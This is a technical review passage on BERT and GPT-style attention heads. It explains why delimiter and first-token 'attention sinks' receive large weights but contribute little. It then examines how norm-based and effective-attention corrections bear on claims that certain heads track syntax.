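[SEP] is the best-known case of a token with large attention weights and a small contribution. Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on about 1,000 Wikipedia passages and found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to [SEP]. A full-length passage has 128 tokens, two of them [SEP], so those two would get 1/64 of the attention if it were spread evenly. Other tokens with little meaning of their own also get a lot of attention, [CLS] in the early layers and full stops and commas in the last ones.

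A token that every row attends to appears as a vertical stripe on an attention map. Kovaleva and colleagues looked for stripes in BERT models fine-tuned for seven language tasks, expecting some to fall on nouns, negations or other words that mattered for the task. They found them almost only at [CLS] and [SEP]. A few heads gave more weight to task-relevant words after fine-tuning, but the amounts were negligible compared with the weight on the delimiters. They concluded that the stripes come from BERT's original training, though they also described attention to delimiters as important for reasoning across sentences.

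### The do-nothing hypothesis

Clark and colleagues found that [SEP] gives more than 90% of its attention to itself and the other [SEP]. This is evidence against the idea that [SEP] is important because it collects information about a passage for other tokens to use, since a token that did this should attend widely across the passage.

They proposed instead that a head attends to [SEP] when its function doesn't apply, and called this a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction with no effect. In one head in layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to [SEP].

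Clark and colleagues supported the idea with gradients, which measure how much BERT's training loss would respond to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, small changes in that attention have very little effect on the loss.

This result suggests that the transformed vector f(xⱼ) may be short. An attention weight αᵢⱼ affects the network only by scaling f(xⱼ), so the gradient for that weight is the dot product of f(xⱼ) with the gradient at the head's output. If f(xⱼ) is very short, the gradient for the weight is close to zero whatever the loss is. But it is also close to zero if f(xⱼ) is long and points in a direction that doesn't affect the loss. Clark and colleagues didn't measure the lengths, so their result doesn't show which explanation is right.

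### Large weights on short vectors

Kobayashi and colleagues measured the vector norms on the same data that Clark and colleagues had used. The raw attention weights reproduced the peaks in the earlier study. When they multiplied the weights by the norms, the contributions of [SEP], [CLS], full stops and commas were generally small.

The reason is that weight and norm tend to offset each other for these tokens, as their rank correlations show.

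| Token type | Rank correlation of weight and norm |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Full stops and commas | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

The paper's appendix describes these as correlations between the weight and the *product* of weight and norm, but that is probably a mistake. Norms vary much less than weights, so for ordinary tokens the product should rise and fall with the weight, and the correlation would be strongly positive instead of −0.06.

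Within a head, a token's transformed vector has the same norm whichever token attends to it, so differences between the rows of one map can't explain why short vectors offset the high attention weights on [SEP]. The offset arises mainly because the heads that give [SEP] the most weight also tend to give it the shortest vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues found this combination of high weight and short vectors in most heads. The matrices keep the [SEP] vector short, and the query determines how much weight it gets.

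These results support the do-nothing hypothesis and provide the mechanism it lacked. A head can't switch off, because its softmax weights have to sum to 1, but it can put most of its weight on a vector that adds almost nothing. The results also count against the view that [SEP] is an important source of information, since a head that attends heavily to [SEP] in the raw map adds little from any token.

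For such heads, the undivided contributions are more informative than the shares. Suppose that in the three-token example a row had weights of 0.05 for "dogs", 0.05 for "bark" and 0.90 for [SEP], with the same norms as before (2.0, 1.5 and 0.2). [SEP] would contribute 0.18 out of a total of 0.355, or about half. Without [SEP], the two words would split all the weight equally and contribute 1.75, so attending to [SEP] reduces the head's total contribution to about a fifth of that. The shares don't show this reduction, and an analyst who saw only them would think that [SEP] mattered a great deal to this head.

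### Why the weight goes to [SEP]

Norms explain why the attention weight on [SEP] has little effect, but not how [SEP] comes to receive that weight. In a Japanese paper on attention to delimiters, *自己注意機構のアテンション重みが特定の種類のトークンに集中する現象と外れ値次元の関係*, Maruta and Matsuzaki (2024) traced much of the weight to a few of the 768 entries in BERT-base's hidden vectors. These entries have unusually large values, especially for delimiters and punctuation. The paper splits the dot product of query and key into one part for each entry of the attended token's vector and averages the parts over 100 sentences.

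In the first head of layer 6, entry 381 adds 28.1 to the dot product when the attended token is [SEP] and 2.0 when it is an ordinary word. Entry 308 adds 0.1 for [SEP] and subtracts 6.7 for an ordinary word. Together they make the dot product 32.9 higher for [SEP] than for an ordinary word, or 4.1 higher after division by √64. The softmax exponentiates this difference, so these two entries alone multiply the weight on [SEP] by about 60 relative to an ordinary word.

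In the last layer, a third entry raises the scores of [SEP], full stops and commas in the same way. Entry 308 doesn't fully explain the early attention to [CLS], because in layer 2 it favours [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation about equally over other words. Something else must put [CLS] ahead of [SEP] and punctuation.

### Effective attention on delimiters

Effective attention removes the part of the attention weights that the value vectors cancel to zero. When Brunner and colleagues applied it to the passages from Clark and colleagues, the [SEP] peak in the middle layers and the punctuation peak in the last few layers both disappeared. Two quite different corrections therefore give the same result for [SEP] in long passages.

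Sun and Marasović tested the method more widely by fine-tuning BERT-base on five tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They sorted the raw and effective maps by shape, using the classifier that Kovaleva and colleagues had built. The table shows the percentage of maps with vertical stripes and the percentage with blocks. Blocks normally indicate attention within one of two sentences.

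| Task | Stripes, raw | Stripes, effective | Blocks, raw | Blocks, effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (RTE) | 27.9 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 32.6 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 31.8 | 13.0 | 3.4 | 25.5 |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 27.9 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 29.3 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 17.6 | 14.6 | 38.5 | 33.8 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 35.5 | 13.6 | 4.0 | 36.0 |

Stripes became rarer on every task. Sun and Marasović also looked at the [CLS] row in the last layer, from which the fine-tuned model makes its prediction. In the raw maps, [SEP] was one of the two most attended token types on every task except QNLI. With effective attention, it kept that position only on SST-2, and nouns, verbs and pronouns gained weight.

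The exact percentages may be unreliable. The raw results for RTE and QNLI are identical in four of the classifier's five categories, which suggests a copying error, so one of the two drops may be wrong. Effective maps can also contain negative weights, which were absent from the raw maps used to train the classifier.

The size of the drop on MRPC is harder to explain. Stripes fell by more than half, even though raw and effective attention are identical below 64 tokens and the sentence pairs Brunner and colleagues used from that dataset average 58 tokens.

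Padding might account for this. Sun and Marasović set a maximum length of 128 tokens, and programs often fill shorter texts up to the maximum with blank tokens. If the value matrix included the blanks, every short text would have a large null space, and the projection could move weight onto positions the head can't attend to. The SST-2 results fit this explanation, because 38.5% of the raw maps count as blocks even though each input is only one sentence, perhaps because a short text surrounded by blanks looks like a block. The fall in stripes may be partly an artefact. The conclusion about [SEP] doesn't depend on that fall, since the norms and the longer Wikipedia passages also support it.

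### The disagreement over [CLS]

Brunner and colleagues had suggested, from a single example, that effective attention ignores both [CLS] and [SEP]. Sun and Marasović found that this holds for [SEP] but not for [CLS], whose effective weight is about the same as its raw weight. This was true whether the attending token was [CLS] or a word. Kobayashi and colleagues, however, had found that both tokens contribute little.

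Both results can be true of the same head, because effective attention depends on whether other tokens could replace a token's vector, while norms depend on that vector's length. The earlier "bark" row can show this with [CLS] in place of [SEP] and transformed vectors that have two entries. "Dogs" is (2, 0) and "bark" is (1.5, 0). In the first case below, [CLS] is (0, 0.2), which points in a different direction from the words. In the second, it is (0.2, 0), which points in the same direction as the words.

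| Measure | "dogs" | "bark" | [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weight, both cases | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Weight × norm, both cases | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Effective attention, own direction | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Effective attention, same direction | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

A short vector keeps all its effective weight if no combination of other tokens' vectors can replace it. Whether this happens with [CLS] in BERT is an open question, but *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, discussed below, reports that in newer models the short vectors of the most attended tokens point in unusual directions.

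The two studies also looked at different models and layers. Kobayashi and colleagues averaged over all rows in every layer of BERT as Google released it, while Sun and Marasović took these measurements in the last layer of fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning trains the model to put its answer in the final [CLS] vector, so [CLS] may well carry more information there. Sun and Marasović think this explains why its weight survives. They describe [CLS] as tied only to fine-tuning, but BERT's original training also used it to predict whether two stretches of text belonged together.

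Someone would have to apply both measures to the same layers of the same model to settle the matter, and Sun and Marasović leave that comparison to future work. Until then, the norm is the better guide to how much [CLS] contributes to a head's output, because effective attention shows only that other tokens don't cancel the weight on [CLS].

### Attention to the first token in language models

In GPT-style models, attention gathers on the first token instead. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, called such tokens attention sinks. They found that in Llama 2 7B, the 4,096th token of a text often gives the first token more than half of its attention in every layer except the bottom two. They saw the same pattern in BERT's attention to [SEP]. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, report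 that in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of all attention goes to the start-of-text marker.

The content of the text has little effect on whether a head has an attention sink. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) count a head as having a sink if the first token receives an average weight above 0.3. By this measure, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B have a sink on ordinary text, and 91% have one on a random string of tokens. Sinks appear even in a model with 14 million parameters.

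The first token's value vectors are short, even though Gu and colleagues found that its hidden vector in Llama 3 8B is far longer than those of other tokens. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) compared the norm of the first token's value with that of a typical value in the same head, and the median ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30 in every model tested. In line with Cunningham and Cirone's findings, the first token's values tend to point slightly against those of other tokens, whereas the other values are roughly perpendicular to one another or point in similar directions. The first token therefore still adds something small and distinctive to the head's output.

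Kobayashi and colleagues reported the short vectors at BERT's [SEP] in 2020, but the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) credits a 2023 paper on compressing transformers with discovering the near-zero values there.

In the first layer of Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found a head that closely resembles Clark and colleagues' layer 8 head. The Gemma head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the opening marker. Of the value vectors they plotted, the apostrophe's is the longest and the opening marker's is the shortest. So the head makes a large change when the previous token is an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

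[SEP] and the first token may also suit this role because each has much the same vector in every text. The first token of a GPT-style model can attend only to itself, so its vector doesn't depend on the rest of the text. [SEP] can attend to the whole passage, but it attends mostly to the two [SEP]s.

The same reasoning applies to diffusion language models, which produce text by refining many positions at once. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) notes that a head's output can't be longer than the weighted sum of the norms of its value vectors, so a head that attends mainly to tokens with short value vectors barely changes the vector it updates.

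However, the heavily attended tokens, or sinks, that helped Binkowski and colleagues detect hallucinations seem to have long value vectors. An analyst therefore has to check the norm of a sink's value vector before treating the sink as a placeholder.

### Deleting a token that adds almost nothing

A token with a tiny contribution can still have a function, so an analyst or an engineer can't assume that removing it is harmless. Deleting [SEP] redistributes its attention weight among the other tokens, as happens when a cache discards a sink, whereas setting its value to zero leaves their weights unchanged.

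The table compares the two for the original "bark" row, assuming, as before, that all the vectors point the same way and that the incoming vector for "bark" has a norm of 3.

| Change to the "bark" row | Weight on "dogs" | Weight on "bark" | Length of head output | Context-mixing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| Value of [SEP] set to zero | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
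| [SEP] deleted | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.88 | 0.31 |

Deleting [SEP] lengthens the output vector by about 1.0, more than eight times [SEP]'s contribution of 0.12. The contribution correctly measures what [SEP] adds to the output, but not how much attention to [SEP] reduces the contributions of other tokens.

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) puts this in general terms. If the sink's value is close to zero, the head's output is approximately

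(1 − weight on the sink) × (output with the sink deleted)

so the sink works as a volume control. In the "bark" row, 0.4 × 1.88 gives the 0.75 in the middle line of the table.

The gradient test of Clark and colleagues misses this effect because it varies one weight and holds the others fixed. If the weight on [SEP] rises from 0.60 to 0.61 and nothing else changes, the output becomes 0.002 longer. In a working head the weights must sum to 1, so the other weights shrink and the output becomes 0.017 shorter, a change about eight times as large. The small gradients for [SEP] are good evidence that its vector adds little, but not that BERT would work the same way with less attention on it.

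Xiao and colleagues showed how much a model can depend on its attention sinks. They ran Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens while keeping only 1,024 tokens in its cache. Perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held the most recent 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it held the book's first four tokens and the most recent 1,020. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the model needed tokens in those positions to take up attention, but their content hardly mattered.

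The damage varies a lot between models. With a cache of 2,048 tokens, losing the first four raised perplexity from 12.12 to 17.90 for Falcon 7B and from 14.99 to 460 for MPT 7B.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much tokens mix. If a deep model mixed at full strength in every layer, its vectors would become more and more alike. As a rough estimate, a token would keep about 8% of its own vector after 12 layers if the context-mixing ratio were 0.19 in every layer, but only about 1% if it were 0.31.

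They tested the idea on Gemma 7B by changing a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", and measuring how far the change spread to other tokens' vectors. It spread much further when they removed the opening marker, and the attention maps became smoother. This fits the theory, but removing the marker also gives the trained model unfamiliar input, which may account for some of the effect. They also predicted that larger models, and models trained on longer texts, would have stronger sinks, and report that both predictions held in the Llama 3.1 family and in models they trained themselves.

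### Other ways for a head to do nothing

If heads attend to the first token in order to do nothing, they should stop once they have another way to do nothing. Gu and colleagues tested this by training small language models with about 60 million parameters. In one version, every head had an extra learned key whose value vector was fixed at zero. The extra key became a sink in 73% of heads, and the first token was no longer a sink in any head. In the standard model, the first token was a sink in 18% of heads. The validation loss hardly changed (3.72 against 3.73).

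Gu and colleagues then gave the extra key a fixed, nonzero value vector and increased that vector's length. At length 1, the key was still a sink in 70% of heads. At length 20, it was a sink in only 1.5%, and the first token had become a sink in 26%. This is stronger evidence than the correlations in BERT, because they set the length themselves and attention shifted in response. During training, heads learn to use a sink whose value vector adds little to their output.

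*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves that, in the limiting case where a head puts all its attention weight on one token, its output is exactly zero only if that token's value vector is zero. The paper also describes training a single head to output zero for flagged tokens and reproduce the others, a task that a head always outputting zero would fail. The head learned to direct attention from the flagged tokens to one token, whose value vector shrank towards zero.

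The placeholder also needs a key that queries can pick out. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model with an extra 1 in the softmax denominator, which is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are both zero. The model still relied on its first tokens: its perplexity was 29,214 without them and 18.01 with four of them. A model trained with a learnable sink token needed only that token to reach 18.01. The zero key may have worked less well because its score is always zero, so a head can give it more attention only by lowering the scores of all the other tokens. But the survey cites a result in which the same change to the softmax cut attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%, so the effect seems to depend on the model or the training.

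Another option is to drop the requirement that weights sum to 1. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 45% to 2.5%, while the loss rose from 3.07 to 3.10. In smaller models, rescaling the sigmoid weights to sum to 1 brought the sinks back.

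The best-tested alternative is a gate on each head's output. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply that output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the vector of the token being updated, so the model can reduce a head's output directly. Average attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. The models also improved, with perplexity falling from 6.03 to 5.76 in one with 15 billion parameters. A simpler gate with one number per head lowered it to 5.79 and added only 1.6 million parameters.

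Each head seems to need its own gate. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the first token still received 30.1% of the attention when all heads shared the same gate scores. This makes sense if the sink lets individual heads switch off while others keep working. The paper says its evidence is limited to texts of up to 128,000 tokens and an architecture that differs from those now in use.

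In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues suggested that designers might build an attention mechanism that can collect almost nothing, since BERT was already using [SEP] for this purpose. A gate makes this possible, but its effect doesn't appear in the attention map. Suppose a gated head gives "dogs" 0.75 and "bark" 0.25, and its gate is at 0.4. Its output is the same as that of an ungated head that gives "dogs" 0.3, "bark" 0.1 and [SEP] 0.6, with the value of [SEP] set to zero. But the gated head's map has no [SEP] column to show that the head is mostly off. For a gated model, the analyst therefore has to apply the gate to each transformed vector before taking its norm.

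## What the corrections changed for heads that track syntax

The corrections overturned the obvious reading of attention to delimiters. Their effect on syntactic heads, whose strongest attention often falls on a word's grammatical partner, is less clear because the usual method for finding these heads already ignores delimiters.

### How a head earns the label

A dependency is a grammatical link between two words, such as a verb and its object, or a noun and its determiner ("the" or "a"). To score a head on one kind of dependency, an analyst takes every word that has such a link in an annotated text and checks whether the head gives its largest weight to the partner. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks*, write the score as

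accuracy = (linked pairs i, j where j gets i's largest weight) / (all linked pairs i, j)

Many related words are a predictable distance apart, so a head's accuracy means little without a baseline. Clark and colleagues compared each head with always picking the word at the best fixed distance for the relation. For direct objects, that is the word two places to the left, which is correct in "chase the cat". This baseline finds the verb 40.0% of the time, while BERT-base's best head finds it 86.8% of the time. For determiners, the best head scores 94.3% and the baseline 51.7%. But for nouns that modify other nouns, as in "stock market", the best head scores 70.4%, barely above the 70.2% from always picking the next word.

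Voita and colleagues, who removed heads from a translation model, called a head syntactic only if it beat this kind of baseline by at least 10%. Htut and colleagues added a second baseline, a BERT-large with random weights. Because they reported the best of 384 heads for each relation, a good score could have been luck, but the random model's best heads did far worse on every relation.

The share of attention heads that count as syntactic depends heavily on the test and the model. In the studies that Limisiewicz and Mareček surveyed, it ranges from 0–8% in one translation study to 46% in a study of BERT.

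The accuracy also covers only words that have the relation being tested. A head that attended to the nearest verb from every word would score well on direct objects without distinguishing them from other words. Clark and colleagues' best head for objects seems more selective, since words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP] in that head. But the score ignores [SEP], so it can't reflect this.

### How norms can change the score

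All three studies leave out delimiters (the end-of-sentence token in Voita and colleagues' translation model) when they look for the largest weight. Shrinking these tokens' contributions therefore can't affect a head's accuracy, which can change only through differences in norm between the remaining tokens.

In an invented example, a head processing "the dogs bark" assigns attention weights from "dogs" of 0.6 to "the" and 0.3 to "bark". If the transformed vectors for those two words have norms of 0.8 and 1.8, their contributions are 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and 0.3 × 1.8 = 0.54. The determiner of "dogs" has the larger weight, but the verb that "dogs" is the subject of makes the larger contribution. If this happened in most sentences, the correction would move the head from the list of determiner heads to the list of subject heads.

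The top word changes whenever the ratio of the two norms exceeds the ratio of the two weights. Here the norms differ by a factor of 2.25 and the weights by a factor of 2. Norms in BERT-base typically span a factor of only about 1.6, so a word whose weight is more than 1.6 times the next highest should usually remain the top word.

Correcting for vector norms is even less likely to change the top word in a sharply focused head. If a head gives one word a weight of 0.8, no other word can have more than 0.2, so another word would need a vector more than four times as long to overtake it. Voita and colleagues found that heads attending to a neighbouring word give their top token more than 0.8 on average. They don't report this figure separately for syntactic heads, which may be less focused.

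Limisiewicz and Mareček also describe dependency alignment, a score that would be affected by the weight on delimiters. It is the total weight on all linked pairs divided by the total weight in the map. In the "bark" row of the three-token example, "dogs" is the top word other than "bark" itself with or without norms, so the accuracy stays the same. But the share going to "dogs" rises from 0.30 to 0.69 when norms are included, mostly because the weight on [SEP] shrinks. An analyst who used dependency alignment without excluding [SEP] would conclude that this head tracks syntax much more closely with norms than without them.

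### Which relations are most exposed

Frequent words tend to have short transformed vectors in BERT, which suggests that correcting for norms would change the scores most for relations that involve those words. This is an inference, and nobody has measured the effect for individual relations.

The direction of attention matters because the norm belongs to the word that receives the weight. In Clark and colleagues' results, the best heads nearly always attend from a dependent to the word it depends on, such as from determiner to noun, auxiliary to main verb, or object to verb. The exception is the object of a preposition, where the preposition attends to its noun. In these cases, the correct answer is usually a noun or a verb, while many of the other candidates are words like "the" and "of". Correcting for norms would tend to reduce the weight on those words, so the best-known accuracies should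 mostly hold or even rise.

The studies exclude delimiters but not punctuation, so a comma or full stop can also receive more attention than the right word. Htut and colleagues even score a punctuation relation. Punctuation also tends to have short vectors, so norm weighting could correct cases where a comma receives only slightly more attention than the right word.

Scores are more likely to fall when the correct answer is itself a common word, as when a noun attends to its determiner, or a verb to its auxiliary or pronoun subject. In the film subtitles that Voita and colleagues used, 32% of subjects are first person and 21% are second person, so more than half are probably words like "I" and "you". Htut and colleagues ignore the direction of each link, so we can't tell from their determiner score whether the head points at the noun or at "the".

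A head that specialises in finding determiners might have learned to give them long vectors. The link between frequency and norm holds on average across all of BERT's heads, but it may not hold for the few that track syntax.

### Program code as a test case

The closest published comparison, *Naturalness of Attention* (Saad and Sharma, 2023), uses code instead of English. It compares CodeBERT's attention maps for 5,000 Java and 5,000 Python snippets with each snippet's syntax tree, which shows how the parts of the code fit together. CodeBERT has 12 layers of 12 heads and was trained on code and natural language.

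They kept every pair of tokens with a score above 0.3 and calculated the percentage of these pairs that share a parent in the tree. They did this once with raw weights and once with weights multiplied by norms and then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The table shows the Python results for the best head in some of the layers.

| Layer | Raw weights | Weights × norms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.8% | 83.4% |
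| 3 | 34.0% | 27.9% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 76.7% |
| 5 | 34.7% | 63.9% |
| 7 | 27.0% | 26.1% |
| 12 | 37.4% | 48.1% |

Norms did better than raw weights in most layers, and agreement in layer 1 was 2.6 times as high with norms. Raw weights did better in layers 3 and 7. For layer 10, the paper reports a higher figure for raw weights in one place (67.8% against 66.6% for norms) and a higher figure for norms in another (59.5% against 57% for raw weights), so at least one pair of figures must be wrong.

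The gains are large, but one weakness of the comparison is that the threshold of 0.3 means different things in the two kinds of map. Raw weights in each row sum to 1, so at most three per row can exceed it. In a rescaled map, the number of pairs that pass depends on the largest entry. One very large entry would leave only a few pairs above the threshold, and a few of the strongest pairs can easily be more accurate than a larger selection. Taking the same number of top pairs from each map would be fairer.

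There is also no fixed-distance baseline. Tokens that share a parent in a program's syntax tree are often close together, so a head that simply attends to a neighbouring token might score well.

Delimiters probably account for some of the gain as well. CodeBERT's start and end markers receive more attention on average than other kinds of tokens but contribute relatively little once norms are included. These markers aren't in a program's syntax tree, but the formula apparently includes them when it counts every pair above the threshold. If so, attention to delimiters lowers the score for raw weights, and including norms reduces this penalty. The BERT studies rule out this effect by excluding delimiters, so Saad and Sharma's results don't show that norms would raise the accuracies for English grammar.

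### Cue words in agreement sentences

The agreement tests in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* use English sentences in which a single cue word determines the masked word. Mohebbi and colleagues scored each layer's map by the share of the masked word's score that goes to the cue and by how high the cue ranks.

Raw attention did worse than random scores at picking out the cue. Multiplying attention by vector norms improved the result considerably, and Value Zeroing did best in every layer.

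Raw attention can do poorly on the agreement tests even if individual syntactic heads find grammatical partners with high accuracy. The tests score whole layers, so one head that finds the subject is mixed with eleven others that may be doing something else. The tests also seem to include delimiters in the ranking, since in one published example the attention-based methods put most of their weight on [CLS].

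A layer that encodes nothing about grammar could score below chance on raw attention just because it attends to delimiters. "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne" has 11 tokens, so random scores give the cue an average share of 1/11, or 0.09. If [CLS] and [SEP] take 60% of the attention and the other nine tokens divide the rest at random, the cue's average share falls to 0.4/9, or 0.04. The ranking measure also falls. With one cue per sentence, it equals 1 divided by the cue's rank, which averages 0.27 for random scores but 0.17 if the delimiters always take the top two ranks.

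Norm weighting would remove most of that handicap, so part of its improvement in these tests may again come from giving delimiters less weight. Repeating the tests on each head separately, without [CLS] and [SEP], would show how much of the improvement concerns grammar.

The cue isn't always directly linked to the masked word by a dependency, either. In "Many teenagers were helping [MASK]", the answer "themselves" has to agree with "teenagers", but it is the object of "helping". A syntactic head that tracks objects should attend to "helping", so it would get no credit in this test.

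### The study that is missing

No one appears to have published BERT dependency scores recomputed with norms, rollout or effective attention. Sun and Marasović come closest, but they compared raw and effective attention by the shape of the map and the type of token, not by grammatical relation.

Rerunning Htut and colleagues' test with effective attention would probably reproduce almost all of their results exactly. They fed their models one sentence at a time, and few English sentences are longer than about 64 tokens, the length above which effective attention starts to differ from raw attention.

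Norms could make a difference, and testing this would require no training. Using the same models and annotated sentences, an analyst would multiply each attention weight within a head by the norm of the corresponding transformed vector, then find the top word again. Where BERT splits a word into pieces, the analyst should add the pieces' weighted vectors before taking the norm, since adding their norms would ignore any cancellation.

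The most useful results would be the accuracy for each relation in each direction under both kinds of score, and the percentage of words whose top partner changes. Choosing the best head on half of the sentences and scoring it on the other half would keep either method from benefiting from a lucky choice among 144 or 384 heads. The study should also report results with and without punctuation, because a gain from ranking commas lower is less interesting than a gain from telling verbs and nouns apart.

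Rollout estimates which input words a head draws information from, rather than which position it attends to. Accuracy could therefore be lower with rollout even when the head attends to the correct position, because the representation at the verb's position may no longer come mainly from the verb.

Researchers still use raw attention weights to identify heads that track syntax. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, score a head by how often its largest weight joins two grammatically linked words. Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, adapted this method to find heads that attend to function words, such as determiners, prepositions and auxiliaries. In a small GPT-2 model trained on ordinary English, a few heads, mostly in layers 3 and 4, gave these words the most attention. Function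 words are common, so if norms in GPT-2 behave as they do in BERT, these heads are among the most likely to look different after correcting for norms.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether their models depend on function words. Blocking attention to and from these words lowered accuracy on grammar tests in most models, and deleting the words lowered it more. This shows that the words matter, but not that the heads with the largest weights on them are the ones that use them.

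### Selecting, passing on and using

Analysts who call a head syntactic may be making any of three claims, each of which needs separate evidence: that the head selects a word's grammatical partner, that it passes on a lot of information from that partner, or that the model uses this information.

| Measure | Selects the partner | Passes on much from it | Model uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest raw weight, against a fixed distance | Yes | No | No |
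| Weight × norm | Not needed | Only how much, not what | No |
| Swapping the head's output between sentences | No | Yes, for what differs between them | Yes, for the task tested |
| Forcing or blocking attention to the partner | No | No | Yes, for the task tested |

Raw weights are the right evidence for which word a head selects, and correcting for vector norms doesn't change that selection. In the invented example, the head selects "the" even though "bark" contributes more. But the weights don't show why a head selects a word. *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* (2022) points out that two words may have a high weight between them because they have similar meanings or refer to the same thing, rather than because of syntax.

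An analyst needs at least the vector norm to show that a head passes on a lot from a word's syntactic partner. Some evidence suggests that values matter for syntax. *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)* (2021) found that value vectors aligned best with dependencies in models fine-tuned to parse sentences, while queries and keys, which determine the attention weights, made no outstanding contribution. But those models were explicitly trained on grammar, unlike BERT.

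A long vector doesn't necessarily carry the relevant information. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of Pythia-1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters, that makes verbs agree with their subjects. They ran the model on pairs of sentences such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" and swapped one head's output between them. Swapping the output of a single head in one of the last layers moved the model's preference between "is" and "are" 68% of the way to its preference in the other sentence. Swapping one of the 256 dimensions of that head's value output moved it 71% of the way, and swapping the other 255 moved it slightly in the wrong direction.

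The norm of a head's output can't show whether that output distinguishes singular from plural subjects. Suppose a head adds (3, 0.2) for a singular subject and (3, −0.2) for a plural one, and later layers use the second entry to determine the subject's grammatical number. Both vectors have a norm of about 3.01, nearly all of it from the first entry, which is unrelated to grammatical number. If the first entry shrank to zero, the norm would fall by more than 90%, but the information that determines the verb form would remain intact.

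Only an intervention can show that the model uses the information. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested four heads in GPT-2 small that attend from verbs to their subjects. Earlier researchers had picked these heads by raw attention weight, using Voita and colleagues' rule. In sentences like "The flower by the bed is", Timkey and Linzen forced all four heads to attend from the verb only to "bed". If the model relied on these heads to find the subject, it should then have preferred "made", which suits a bed, to "blooming".

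They measured this on a scale where 1 means the model treats "flower" as the subject and 0 means it treats "bed" as the subject. Forcing the heads to attend to "bed" lowered the average over their 48 sentences only from 0.94 to 0.72. They compared this with redirecting four other heads chosen at random. The random heads had the larger effect in 12.3% of simulations when the comparison used the two test words, and in 3.5% when it used all possible next words. Only the second result meets the usual 5% threshold for concluding that the subject heads have an unusually large effect.

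The forced attention was probably stronger than the heads' normal attention, which makes its small effect more striking. Heads in GPT-style models often put much of their weight on the first token, whose value vector is short, so moving the full weight to one noun can make the output much larger than usual. Timkey and Linzen suggest that the model may also have information about the subject elsewhere. Choosing heads by raw weight may also have picked out the wrong ones, if other heads give the subject less weight but pass on more from it.

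An attention link seems to matter more when the model has no alternative to it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a tiny model with two layers of one head each, trained on sentences without redundant clues to the subject's number. Blocking the link between verb and subject in the second layer cut accuracy to about 50%, which is chance, in three of four training runs. In the fourth, part of the information took another route through the first layer.

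Some researchers now reverse the order, finding the heads by intervention before looking at their attention. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied verb endings in 29 languages. They replaced each head's output with its output for a different subject, such as "she" instead of "I", and recorded how much this restored the matching verb form. They then measured how much attention the 20 most important heads gave to the subject. This order avoids assuming that the heads with the largest weights are the important ones. However, the attention figures are still raw weights, so they show which words these heads attend to but not how much each word contributes to their output.

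A model that uses grammatical links may still depend more on which words often occur together. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, split the final vector of a small OPT model into one part per input token, then removed each part and measured how far the probability of the next word fell. These drops correlated only weakly with attention weights. Words that often occur with the next word mattered most, followed by grammatical links.

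A model may also depend on syntactic heads differently during training than after it. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tracked an attention score like Clark and colleagues' while training BERT. The score rose abruptly, and performance on grammar tests jumped soon afterwards. When they penalised large weights between grammatically linked words throughout training, performance did not make that jump. In principle, heads could have compensated for smaller weights with longer vectors, but evidently this wasn't enough. However, among models trained from different random seeds, those with higher attention scores did not do better on the grammar tests.
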